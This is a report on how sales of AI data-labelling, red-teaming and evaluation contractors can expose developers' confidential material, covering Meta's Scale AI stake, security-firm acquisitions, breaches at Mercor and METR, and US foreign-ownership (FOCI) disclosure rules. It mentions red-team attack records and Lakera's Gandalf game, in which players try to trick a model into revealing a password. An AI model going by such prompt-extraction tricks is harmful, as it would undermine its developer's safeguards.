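# Safeguards When Contractors Holding AI Safety and Training Data Change Owners

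## What AI contractors hold and how a sale puts it at risk

Companies that develop large AI models outsource part of their training and testing to vendors. These vendors recruit people to rate a model's answers, write examples for it to learn from, or try to make it misbehave before its release. Developers have to give them confidential material for this work, and sometimes access to unreleased models. When a vendor changes owners, the new owner may be able to read the material or decide how the work continues. American defence contracting has had a similar problem for decades. The US government handles it with rules on foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), which restrict what the foreign owner of a defence contractor can see and decide. How much of this system would help an AI vendor's customers depends on what the vendor holds, the form of the sale and the buyer.

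Even without a sale, many people have some access, and that access is not tightly controlled. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in August 2026 that roughly 50,000 people had used its platforms for collecting human feedback over eleven months, in about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Outside vendors had vetted these people, and by Anthropic's account, an attacker could probably have been hired at one of the vendors before April 2026.

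### The material and how it reaches a vendor

Red-team results are records of deliberate attempts to make a model fail or cause harm, including the inputs that worked. Anyone who reads them learns attacks that keep working until the developer fixes the weaknesses they exploit. The records can also contain the harmful output itself. When Anthropic had one of its models search the feedback traffic for dangerous biological content, it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 of the 440 from outside came from red-teaming exercises.

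Alignment data means the examples, ratings, grading rules and test tasks that a developer uses to train or check how a model behaves. A competitor with this data can work out what the developer is trying to teach, what it counts as a good answer and where it thinks its model is weak. Once a developer can train on the answers to test tasks, a high score on those tasks is little evidence of how its model behaves.

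Customers take this kind of loss seriously. In March 2026 attackers got into Mercor, a data supplier valued at $10 billion, through a poisoned version of a widely used open-source library. They may have taken training methods as well as personal data, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations. Three competing developers had reason to worry about the same supplier, even though nobody had bought it. A buyer of such a firm would not need to break in to get this kind of material.

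Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters or logs, and can train away its refusals. Most vendors don't need them, and developers guard them more closely than anything else. In describing its work on protecting data while a model runs, Anthropic raised the possibility of limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold readable weights. Because weights are very large files, such a limit would presumably make them slow to steal.

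The method used to transfer material also determines what is on the vendor's machines when the vendor is sold. The simplest method is to send a copy, as often happens with ratings and grading rules. The vendor keeps those copies through a change of owner unless the customer gets them deleted, and even then the customer has to rely on the vendor's assurance that no backup remains.

The vendor's staff can also work inside the customer's own systems. In October 2026 Anthropic brought in six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and gave them company equipment, desks and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). A customer that hears of a sale can end this kind of access the same day, but it can do nothing about what the staff remember.

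The third route is an interface through which the vendor sends inputs to a model and gets outputs back. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and the developer can cancel the vendor's credentials. But the vendor accumulates outputs, so even a red-teaming firm with only interface access holds a library of red-team results. In February, METR (2026) set out its precautions for such material. Only researchers working on a given evaluation may generate or see the model's outputs. Staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename, even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and each evaluation gets a secret copy of the code. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models in March and had probed its systems in May, once trying to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR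 believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either incident.

Contractors' own workers can also misuse access to a model's interface. According to The Next Web's account of the August disclosure, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and used them outside their assigned work. One of the models was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, and nobody took weights, but the path had been open for several weeks. A customer can cancel access quickly, but only if it knows about the problem.

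### What METR saw at Anthropic

The deepest access an outside evaluator has publicly described goes beyond all of these materials. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to the work from August 12 to October 29, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's own list of what it saw, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes measurements from several stages of training, the scores of internal models and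 forecasts for a future one. Anthropic also gave METR a private version of its report on the risks of its models, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

Much of that was never made public. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to say so, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The people who did the assessment still know what was in those passages. A rival would gain that kind of information by hiring them, or by buying a firm that had done the same work.

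METR cannot be bought in the ordinary sense, because it is a nonprofit funded by donations. It takes no payment for its evaluations, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But other organisations are taking on this work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture as evaluators. It explains that evaluators need extensive access because some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so Anthropic shows it to evaluators and has them publish reasoned conclusions. As the public relies more on evaluators in this way, they accumulate more secrets, often from several developers at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most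 capable internal models. A commercial firm with that access would be an attractive purchase for any of the four.

### How a vendor changes hands

Sales of AI suppliers may become common. *What if the company running your AI gets sold?* (Friesen, 2026) reports that the research firm Gartner concluded that most specialised AI suppliers will not survive on their own this decade. That forecast covers AI suppliers in general, and data and testing firms are only a small part of them. What a customer stands to lose depends heavily on the form of the deal.

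| Transaction | What the new party gets | What becomes of customers' material |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase of all shares | The whole company, including its staff, debts and contracts | It stays in the same company, under a new owner |
| Minority stake | Some of the shares, often with a board seat, vetoes or a right to internal reports | It stays with the vendor, though the investor may learn of it through the board |
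| Asset sale | The contracts, datasets, software or teams that the buyer picks | It moves to the buyer if it is part of the package and the contracts allow the transfer |
| Insolvency sale | Whatever the person or court in charge of the insolvency sells to pay creditors | It may go to the highest bidder, at short notice |
| Hiring of founders alongside an investment | Key people, plus shares or a licence to the technology | The files stay, but the knowledge leaves |

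A purchase of all the vendor's shares can be the hardest kind of sale for a customer to object to. The customer's contract is still with the same legal company, so it normally continues, and the customer has no special right to leave unless it negotiated one. In an asset sale, the contract has to move to a new party, which often requires the customer's consent. Insolvency is worse for the customer than either kind of sale, because the managers who promised confidentiality may no longer be in control, and training data may be among the few things the vendor has left to sell.

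A change of control is a transaction that gives a new party power over a company's decisions. It does not require a majority of the shares. An investor with 20 percent, a board seat and a veto over the budget may have considerable power. A large company can also buy non-voting shares and hire the founder, as Meta did with the data supplier Scale AI in 2025, and then say that control has not changed. A rule that covers only voting power would miss a founder who takes knowledge of customers' plans to the investor.

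### Buyers and harms

The damage from a sale takes three forms, which call for different remedies. Disclosure means that the new owner, or someone it answers to, sees material that the customer meant to keep from it. Nobody can undo that. Interference means that the owner changes the work. For example, it could have the vendor deliver worse alignment data to a competitor, skip awkward tests or delay a customer's job. A customer can sometimes catch this by checking the data or repeating a test elsewhere. Loss of independence or continuity means that the vendor's findings stop being credible because of who owns it, or that the vendor stops serving its customers altogether. This can happen even if every file stays secure and every employee behaves well.

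A company from a hostile state raises concerns about both disclosure and interference. Its government may be able to order it to hand over what it learns, and red-team results are worth more to an intelligence service than to most businesses. An allied foreign company usually poses a less direct risk. For instance, it might resell the vendor or share staff and computer systems with offices in riskier countries. Allied ownership is also ordinary. For example, Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, is legally based in Ireland.

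A domestic rival of the vendor's customers would have less use for a list of attacks than an adversary's spies would, but it would find alignment data very useful, along with knowing what its competitors have ordered and when. Because the customers know this, they may leave as soon as they hear of the deal, and they would then lose the vendor's services even if the rival never opened a file.

A developer that buys the firm testing its models learns little new about them, but other people lose their reason to believe the results. Anthropic says evaluators should have no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it, and a subsidiary depends on its parent. If the firm also tests competitors' models, the buyer gains those competitors' secrets.

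Some of this pressure exists without any purchase, and rules about ownership would not address it. Bot Mutiny reported that, during METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

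### What FOCI mitigation is

A US contractor is under foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI) when a foreign party has power over it that could expose protected information or harm its work. The FOCI rules apply to cleared contractors, which are companies the US government has approved to handle classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees these contractors for the Department of Defense. If DCSA finds FOCI, it can require mitigation, which limits what the foreign owner can access, or negation, which removes nearly all of the owner's power over the company. The foreign owner keeps its shares in both cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Contractors and Efforts to Mitigate Foreign Influence* (2026) describes these rules as part of the National Industrial Security Program, which a presidential order created in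 1993 to protect classified information released to contractors.

The system has dealt with disclosure and interference for three decades, but it applies to classified work. A vendor that sells ratings and red-teaming only to private AI developers normally has no classified contract, so a company from a hostile state could buy it without triggering FOCI rules, although other government reviews might apply. The rules also address only foreign owners. If an American developer bought a cleared vendor that tests its models or holds its competitors' alignment data, DCSA would have no FOCI problem to mitigate.

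## Ownership changes at AI data and testing firms since 2024

In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a San Francisco company that supplies training data to AI developers and governments. Several of Scale's biggest customers were AI developers competing with Meta. The deal is unusually well documented in public, though much of what is known about the customers' reactions comes from anonymous sources.

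Scale's annotators range from historians to scientists, and a single annotation can cost as much as $100, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025). Customers often gave Scale proprietary data and prototype products for this work. Reuters put Scale's 2024 revenue at $870 million. Its sources said Google, the largest customer, paid Scale about $150 million that year, which would be roughly a sixth of the total.

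### What Meta bought

Meta and Scale announced the deal on June 12, 2025. A Scale spokesperson confirmed that Meta would get 49 percent of the company but no voting power (The American Bazaar, 2025). The deal valued Scale at about $29 billion, roughly twice its previous valuation. Alexandr Wang, Scale's co-founder and chief executive, left with a small group of employees to lead Meta's AI work but kept his seat on Scale's board. Jason Droege, the chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive. Scale said it would stay independent and that the agreement would "substantially expand" its business with Meta (Fortune, 2025).

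It is less clear who ended up with the votes. *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal*, in the startup newsletter Newcomer, cited one person familiar with the terms who said that Meta would transfer its voting rights to Wang and that he had not had voting control before. This is consistent with Scale's statement that Meta has no voting power, because Wang would hold the votes personally. But Wang now runs Meta's AI work, so if the source was right, a Meta executive gained control of a company that held training data belonging to Meta's competitors. US merger-notification rules are based mainly on voting shares, and foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) rules would not cover the deal because Meta is American.

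The money seems to have gone largely to Scale's shareholders. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta would pay in cash. Newcomer reported that Scale's investors would receive the money as a dividend and keep some of their shares. One investor told Newcomer that the deal was essentially an exit, and saw no future for "Scale as Scale".

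### Scale's assurances

Six days after the announcement, Lennon and Levinson's *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (2025) set out Scale's promises on the company's blog. Scale would not give Meta access to its internal systems or to customers' confidential information. Meta's orders would have the same protections and restrictions as any other customer's, and Scale would keep each customer's data isolated from the rest. Wang would have no part in day-to-day management, including any work for customers, and would have to keep Scale's information confidential. Scale's guidelines provided for directors to recuse themselves from matters in which they had a conflict of interest. On July 1, Droege said that Meta, a customer since 2019, had no "preferential access" to anything (Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025)).

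These promises protect files better than they protect knowledge. Suppose a rival of Meta triples its order for examples of one kind of reasoning. Scale's board might well hear about it, because it affects revenue, and Meta would then learn something about the rival's next model even if nobody from Meta opened a dataset. Recusal only helps if somebody spots the conflict before the information reaches the director. Lennon and Levinson did not explain who would decide when a director had a conflict, or whether anyone outside Scale would check. They also didn't mention the employees who had gone to Meta with Wang.

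They did point to outside security tests and to Scale's compliance with SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP, which the US government uses to approve cloud services. Meeting these standards is some evidence that Scale controls access to its systems in general, but very little evidence about what a director might tell an employer.

Lennon and Levinson compared Wang's position to that of "any outside director", meaning a board member who does not help run the company. FOCI agreements define the term much more strictly, requiring that an outside director have had no earlier tie to the company or its owner. That would exclude Wang, who had founded the company and worked for its owner.

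### How customers reacted

Within two days of the announcement, Reuters reported that Google planned to cut ties with Scale. Its sources said that companies competing with Meta feared exposing their research priorities and plans. The evidence varies a good deal by customer.

| Customer | Reported reaction | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Planned to leave on all key contracts, having meant to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025 | Five unnamed sources told Reuters of the split, and one gave the amount; Google declined to comment |
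| Microsoft | Backing away | Unnamed sources cited by Reuters; Microsoft declined to comment |
| xAI | Looking to leave | One unnamed source cited by Reuters; xAI did not respond |
| OpenAI | Phasing out its work with Scale | Confirmed by an OpenAI spokesperson |

OpenAI is the only one of the four that confirmed its decision, but it is the weakest example of a customer leaving because of the deal. On June 13 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference in Paris that OpenAI would keep buying from Scale, one of its many data suppliers. She expected more acquisitions in the industry and argued that companies would slow innovation if they refused to work with each other because of them (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI*). Within a week a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale, but said this had started before Meta's investment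 because OpenAI needed more specialised data than Scale could provide. The spokesperson added that Scale met only a small fraction of OpenAI's data needs (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). This explanation is probably true, because Reuters' sources had already said that OpenAI decided to pull back several months earlier, though a company might prefer it to admitting that it feared a rival.

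Three of Reuters' sources said Google had also been gradually spreading its orders among more suppliers for over a year. They said the deal prompted Google to plan to leave altogether.

Scale's contractors provide some separate evidence that customers stopped work. Nguyen (2025), in *How Meta’s $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up*, relayed interviews in which contractors described dashboards with few or no projects. Three people on a project for xAI said that it had been on hold since the announcement, and a contractor who had done Google-related tasks said that work might have "dried up almost completely". Scale's competitors reported rising demand. The chief executive of Handshake said demand had tripled overnight, and the chief executive of Turing said that the firm had secured $50 million in potential contracts in two weeks. Both executives were promoting their firms, and potential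 contracts are not revenue. Still, the accounts from contractors and competitors together suggest that customers did leave Scale.

### Scale's business since the deal

About a month after the deal, Scale cut roughly 14 percent of its workforce. In September 2025, Droege told a conference in Washington that the company had "grown every single month since the deal happened", according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025). He put revenue from the newer business of building AI applications at $200–300 million and called the data business "very, very large", without giving a figure.

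Later numbers make the monthly growth Droege described look less impressive. Before the deal, people expected Scale to reach $2 billion in revenue in 2025, according to Newcomer. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scale was aiming for more than $1 billion in 2026, not far above the $870 million Reuters reported for 2024. Droege could still have been right if Scale was growing from the low point it reached when customers left.

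Government customers stayed, as Reuters' sources had predicted. In September 2025 Scale announced a Defense Department agreement worth up to $100 million, on top of an earlier $99 million deal with the US Army. In November 2026 it was still publishing advice for public agencies, based on what Mohamed, in *The Anatomy of AI Deployment*, called dozens of deployments. The Defense Department does not compete with Meta, and neither do newer customers such as BP and the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, so Google's main reason for leaving did not apply to them.

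Scale has moved its business toward these customers. In July 2026 it chose Francis deSouza, former chief operating officer of Google Cloud, as its permanent chief executive. It also said its applications business was on track to overtake its data business within 18 months, according to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026). *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) describes this as a repositioning, though deSouza told Axios that the need for data labelling would keep growing too.

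In early December 2026, Scale confirmed that it was cutting jobs on its frontier data team, which helps AI developers refine and evaluate their models. A person familiar with the matter put the number at dozens. Faisal said the team's customers included OpenAI and Google. If that is accurate, the two companies either never left completely or came back, which is hard to reconcile with the 2025 reports. Scale says it works with "many of the major frontier labs" but did not name them when it announced deSouza's appointment. It is therefore uncertain whether Google went through with its plan.

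Scale described its founder, Wang, as an ordinary board member in June 2025, but by July 2026 it was calling him "Chairman of the Board" (Scale AI, 2026). *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reported that he was still Meta's chief AI officer that autumn, and Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026) listed both jobs on December 1. A chair usually helps set the board's agenda and talks to the chief executive more than other directors do. This makes recusal harder to manage, since the chair may learn what an item is about while deciding whether to put it on the agenda. When Scale announced deSouza's appointment, it didn't explain how its confidentiality rules apply to a chair who works for a customer's competitor.

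### Purchases of testing firms

Most buyers of firms that test AI systems have been security companies. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, and Check Point agreed to buy Lakera. All three targets sold tools for finding weaknesses in AI systems or blocking attacks on them, mostly to businesses that use AI.

A security company has less reason than Meta to want a customer's training plans, because it does not sell a competing frontier model. But it can use red-team results, since known attacks help it build better filters. Lakera, for example, runs a public game called Gandalf, in which players try to trick a model into revealing a password, and learns from their attempts. Such a collection of attacks is part of what makes a security firm worth buying. A customer needs to know whether attacks found on its own systems go into the shared collection,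 and whether a new owner can change that.

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo, announced in March 2026, is closer to the Scale case. Promptfoo makes a widely used open-source tool that developers can use to test AI applications and compare models from competing companies. OpenAI said it expected to keep developing the open-source version. It then scheduled its own hosted testing service, Evals, to close on November 30, 2026. *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026) advises developers on moving their tests to Promptfoo.

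Anyone can run Promptfoo's open-source tool on their own machines and read or copy its code. This gives users some protection that Scale's customers lacked, because they can keep using an old version if they dislike the new owner's changes. It does not protect results that a business has already stored with Promptfoo. A business that uses Promptfoo to choose between OpenAI's models and a competitor's also now relies on a tool that OpenAI owns. Even without rigging any tests, OpenAI could benefit by adding tests for its own models sooner than for others, and few users would notice.

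Foreign ownership has been common in this market for years. Check Point, which bought Lakera, is Israeli, and Lakera is Swiss with an office in San Francisco. Among data vendors, two American firms were sold to foreign buyers: the Australian company Appen bought Figure Eight, a labelling firm, in 2019, and Canada's Telus International bought Lionbridge AI in 2020. All of these buyers came from countries friendly to the United States. A developer may therefore already be sending its data to a foreign-owned vendor, without any new sale.

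### Leaving as a remedy

Google already had suppliers other than Scale, and two of Reuters' sources said the way data-labelling contracts work would let it leave quickly. Leaving would have been harder for a smaller developer that relied on one vendor.

Leaving Scale also stops only the flow of new material. By June 2025 Google had spent at least $150 million on work that showed Scale what Google wanted its models to learn. A former employee told Forbes that some Scale staff worried about what access Meta might get to past projects, even though most contracts required Scale to delete the data once a project ended, according to Nguyen. Even if Scale deleted all the data, Wang and the others who moved to Meta would still have whatever they remembered of it.

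Reports on the deal describe customers' fears that their data would be exposed, but none identifies a case in which Meta obtained or misused another customer's data through Scale. After almost eighteen months of press attention, that is some evidence that it didn't happen. But the kind of leak customers feared most would be very hard to detect. If Meta had learned that a rival was investing heavily in some type of training data, it might have done the same, and to outsiders this would look like an independent decision.

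Moving to a vendor with no such owner also carries risks. OpenAI increasingly relied on Mercor, among other firms, instead of Scale, according to a person who spoke to Metz. Attackers broke into Mercor in March 2026. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, had told Reuters in June 2025 that many developers wanted to hire data labellers in-house to keep their data secure. Doing so removes the risk that a future vendor will change owners, but previous vendors still know what they learned from working for the developer.

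## How a contractor's foreign ties are defined and disclosed

A company with no foreign shareholders can still come under the FOCI rules if, for example, a loan or customer contract gives a foreign party power over it. Contractors have to look for such ties themselves and declare them on a government form, the SF 328. DCSA then decides whether the ties amount to FOCI and what to do about them.

The Defense Department has proposed extending this process to some unclassified contracts, according to Covington's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026).

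### The legal test

Two federal regulations use nearly the same test for foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI). A US company is under FOCI when a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters affecting its management or operations, in a way that could give someone unauthorised access to classified information or harm the company's work on a classified contract. Section 2004.34 of title 32, reproduced in eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, is addressed to the agencies that grant clearances. Section 117.11 of the same title, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), also sets out what contractors must do.

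The foreign party's power can be direct or indirect, and can come from shares, a contract, or influence over the appointment of a single board member. It counts even if the foreign party could use it but never has. The DCSA web page *Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence* gives a wider definition, which covers power "whether or not exercised, and whether or not exercisable". That would presumably include a lender's right to take over operations after a default that has not happened.

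The test covers disclosure and interference but not loss of independence. DCSA would have little reason under the test to object if a foreign company bought the firm that evaluated its products, as long as the firm still protected all secrets and completed all its work.

A "foreign interest" is a foreign government or its representative, a business organised under foreign law, or any person who is not a US citizen or national, so a founder with a green card counts. Section 117.11 first refers to the power of a foreign interest, but its next clause mentions only a foreign government exercising that power, which, read literally, would exclude private buyers. This looks like a drafting slip, because section 2004.34 uses "foreign interest" in both places and both regulations treat government ownership as just one factor among several.

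### The nine questions

The newest version of the form dates from February 2026, according to GSA's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2026). In *FOCI and the SF-328* (July 2026), Jones describes it as having nine questions and the same percentages as the previous version, the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025).

| Question | Subject | When the contractor must answer yes |
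|---|---|---|
| 1 | Owners | Foreign persons hold 5 percent or more of any class of shares, or of the capital committed, directly or indirectly |
| 2 | Holdings abroad | The contractor owns 10 percent or more of a foreign business |
| 3 | Board and management | Any foreign person is a director or manager |
| 4 | Control | Any foreign person has power over appointments or decisions, used or unused |
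| 5 | Contracts | The contractor has any contract, grant, side letter or understanding with a foreign person |
| 6 | Debt | The contractor has any debt or other obligation to a foreign person |
| 7 | Income | One foreign person supplied 5 percent or more of last year's revenue or net income, or all foreign persons together supplied 15 percent |
| 8 | Managers' other roles | Any manager or director also works for, advises or represents a foreign person |
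| 9 | Everything else | Any other fact suggests that a foreign person could get at government information or harm government work |

Older guides give different thresholds. The questions that FISWG (2017), a Florida group for industrial security staff, reproduced had a 30 percent threshold for total foreign income and, in a separate question, a 10 percent threshold for shares held in "nominee" or "street" names, which do not identify the real owner. The 2025 revision halved the income threshold and moved nominee shares into Question 1, as Holland & Knight (2025) noted. Contractors must now explain nominee holdings of 5 percent or more. They must also identify each foreign institution that holds at least 5 percent of the voting stock and report whether any investor has tried, even unsuccessfully, to influence appointments or strategy.

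Only three of the questions have a percentage threshold. For the others, one foreign director or one foreign loan is enough to require disclosure, and a loan from an American company under foreign control counts as foreign. A contractor with foreign debt has to describe the collateral, any right to convert the debt into shares, and any terms under which an outsider could take over operations.

Question 5 would require a lot of paperwork from an AI data vendor. A contractor with many small foreign dealings can often summarise them by country, provided they have nothing to do with defence or nuclear work and bring in under 5 percent of its income. But it must always identify suppliers of foreign products or services that it uses on government contracts. If a vendor used freelancers abroad to rate answers for a government model, it would presumably have to list them.

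The form covers arrangements that a rule about voting shares would miss. If Meta had been a foreign company when it invested in Scale AI, its 49 percent stake would have required Scale to answer yes to Question 1 even if the shares carried no votes, because the question applies to any class of shares. Scale would have had to answer yes to Question 8 because Alexandr Wang worked at Meta and sat on Scale's board. It would also have had to report its contracts with Meta and, if they were large enough, the income from them.

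A company officer signs the form in front of a witness. Knowingly making a false statement on it is a crime, and the company can lose its clearance if it leaves something out. The government estimates that the form takes an average of 100 minutes to complete. Jones treats that as a minimum, because a company with real foreign ownership also has to attach shareholder agreements, ownership charts and governing documents. Bloomberg Law's *DOD Tightens Oversight on Foreign Investments, Helps Contractors* (2025) reported that DCSA rejects more than 70 percent of clearance applications, mostly because of faulty SF 328 paperwork.

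Some of the confusion comes from the definition of "foreign person" in the foreign-investment regulations. It includes any entity that a foreign person controls or could control, so a company registered in Delaware can count as a foreign person. One security officer with 30 years' experience, commenting on the draft of the new form, complained that most companies look at ownership and forget about control. The Defense Department replied that the comment was "not germane" to the form, according to OMB.report's *Responses to FRN Comments*.

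### How DCSA weighs the answers

A yes does not mean that a company is under FOCI. DCSA decides by considering eight factors together:

- any record of spying on US targets, whether for economic or government purposes
- any enforcement action over unauthorised transfers of technology
- the record of complying with US laws and contracts
- the type and sensitivity of the information the company would handle
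- the source, nature and extent of the foreign involvement, traced up through every parent company
- security agreements between the United States and the other country
- full or partial ownership by a foreign government
- anything else that shows a foreign party could control or influence the company

The regulations attach no weights or scores to these factors, so two companies with identical ownership percentages can get different results. A contractor would have to answer yes to Question 1 whether a Canadian pension fund or a Chinese state-owned company held 8 percent of it, but the two investors differ on at least the last three factors. DCSA can therefore respond to risks that ownership percentages don't reflect, but the outcome is also hard for a buyer to predict.

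DCSA used to concentrate on how much of a company foreigners owned. Since 2015 it has paid more attention to control and influence, according to the law firm White & Case's *FOCI Update* (2023). The remedy depends on the type of foreign tie. If the problem is a loan, the contractor may have to renegotiate or repay it. If the problem is one large foreign customer, the contractor may have to find other sources of income. If the problem is ownership, DCSA normally requires a formal commitment from the company's board or an agreement that restricts the owner.

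### From first talks to a signed agreement

Suppose a German software company wants to buy a cleared American firm that red-teams models for the Defense Department. The American firm must report in writing when it enters discussions that may reasonably lead to foreign ownership or control, which happens well before a contract exists. Once negotiations over a purchase begin, it must also tell DCSA the type of deal and the buyer's identity, and include a plan for dealing with the FOCI. It must hand over the purchase and shareholder agreements, any loan agreements and its governing documents, and update its SF 328 when the facts on it change materially.

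This order of events helps DCSA because it can raise objections while the parties can still change the deal. But it depends on the firm reporting on time, and auditors have documented late reports. It is also unclear which later changes are "material". The same security officer warned that without a definition, some companies would report too little and others too much. The Defense Department did not change the form and referred to the existing regulation, which lists events such as a change of ownership but does not define "material".

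The firm's notice goes to the government, and its private customers have no general right to see it. However, if the firm is a subcontractor, it must tell the company above it in the contract that it has filed a notice. An AI developer would therefore learn that something had changed if it had hired the firm for part of a classified contract, but not if it had hired the firm for ordinary commercial testing.

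Private assessors who check defence contractors' cybersecurity hold records of the contractors' weaknesses, much as an AI evaluator holds red-team results. One commenter on the draft form asked whether an assessor had to disclose a possible foreign takeover before sharing past assessment data. The Defense Department did not answer the question and referred it to the office in charge of the assessment programme.

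DCSA then reviews the case. *DCSA Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence Update* (Kitzman, 2023) lists the stages as initial triage, analysis of threats and weaknesses, selection of mitigation measures, implementation, and oversight. Five DCSA offices review new applicants, according to White & Case. The firm found that cases generally took more than a year, both for applicants with FOCI and for cleared companies that had newly come under it. Missing documents and requests to depart from the standard agreements lengthened the process.

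The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for national security risks, may examine the German deal at the same time. Its process is separate and has its own deadlines. If DCSA and the firm cannot agree on the main terms of a plan, DCSA can recommend that CFIUS open a full investigation.

In the last step, the parties sign an agreement, which DCSA treats as final only after approving any supplements it required, such as a plan for separating the two companies' computer networks. After that, the firm has to keep reporting changes. DCSA also monitors the news and automated data feeds, so it may notice a change that the firm fails to report.

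### Access while the case is open

During that year or more, a company's access to classified information depends on whether it already has a clearance. A new applicant under FOCI gets no access until protective measures are in place. An existing contractor may keep its clearance while it negotiates in good faith, as long as nothing indicates that classified information is at risk. DCSA can still suspend, or "invalidate", the clearance until the contractor puts an acceptable plan into effect.

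If a contractor cannot or will not agree to suitable measures, DCSA invalidates its clearance. Jones, drawing on the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that the contractor then cannot receive new classified contracts or material while it fixes the problem. If no measures could remove the danger, DCSA revokes the clearance altogether.

The two groups are treated differently because an applicant has no classified work to interrupt, while cutting off an existing contractor could stop a project that the government needs. But the existing contractor already has classified information. If the German company completes its purchase before DCSA approves an agreement, the firm may keep working under its new owner with only temporary protections, or none beyond its usual security rules. This is allowed only if DCSA has seen no sign of danger, but DCSA may have seen none because it has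 not looked. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) found that DCSA carries out less than 40 percent of its required inspections of contractor facilities.

### A start-up with foreign money in its venture fund

Ownership is harder to trace when it runs through an investment fund. Suppose a start-up that tests AI models applies for a clearance, and an American venture fund owns 20 percent of the start-up. An American general partner runs the fund, but most of the money comes from limited partners, who normally leave the decisions to the general partner.

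One limited partner, a foreign government's investment fund, supplied 30 percent of the money. Multiplying the two stakes gives it an indirect 6 percent of the start-up, so the start-up must answer yes to Question 1. The factor about government ownership also applies. Three private investors from a second country supplied 10 percent each, which gives each of them 2 percent of the start-up. None reaches the threshold alone, but the instructions require the start-up to identify holders from the same country who together have 5 percent or more, and these three together have 6 percent.

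The last foreign investor supplied 15 percent of the fund through a Delaware company, so its indirect stake is 3 percent. That is too small for Question 1 to cover, and the start-up may think the investor is American. NCSC's *Protecting U.S. Emerging Technology Companies from Investment by Foreign Threat Actors* (2024), a US counterintelligence bulletin, warns of this kind of structure, in which foreign actors take minority or limited-partner stakes and send the money through intermediaries to hide where it came from.

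DCSA expects companies to identify a fund's general and limited partners, and to disclose an investor's right to send an observer to board meetings, according to White & Case. DLA Piper's *DCSA updates SF-328 for cleared US government contractors and academic institutions* (2025) reported that the 2025 form also requires more detail about how funds are structured and governed. But the start-up can only pass on what the fund tells it. The Defense Department requires "reasonably good faith efforts" to answer fully, so a start-up that made proper enquiries and got a misleading reply would probably have met its duty.

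Information rights are an even bigger gap. The 3 percent investor might have a side letter with the fund that entitles it to quarterly reports on each company the fund owns. These reports could show which customers were ordering more tests, and of what kind. Question 5 doesn't cover the letter because the start-up isn't a party to it. Question 9 might, but only if the start-up knew about the letter and thought it could expose government information or harm government work. A report on commercial orders would probably do neither, even though it would be useful to a competing AI developer.

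But if a foreign person controls the general partner, the fund itself counts as foreign. The start-up then has to report the whole 20 percent, even if every limited partner is American.

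## The five FOCI agreements and the controls they impose

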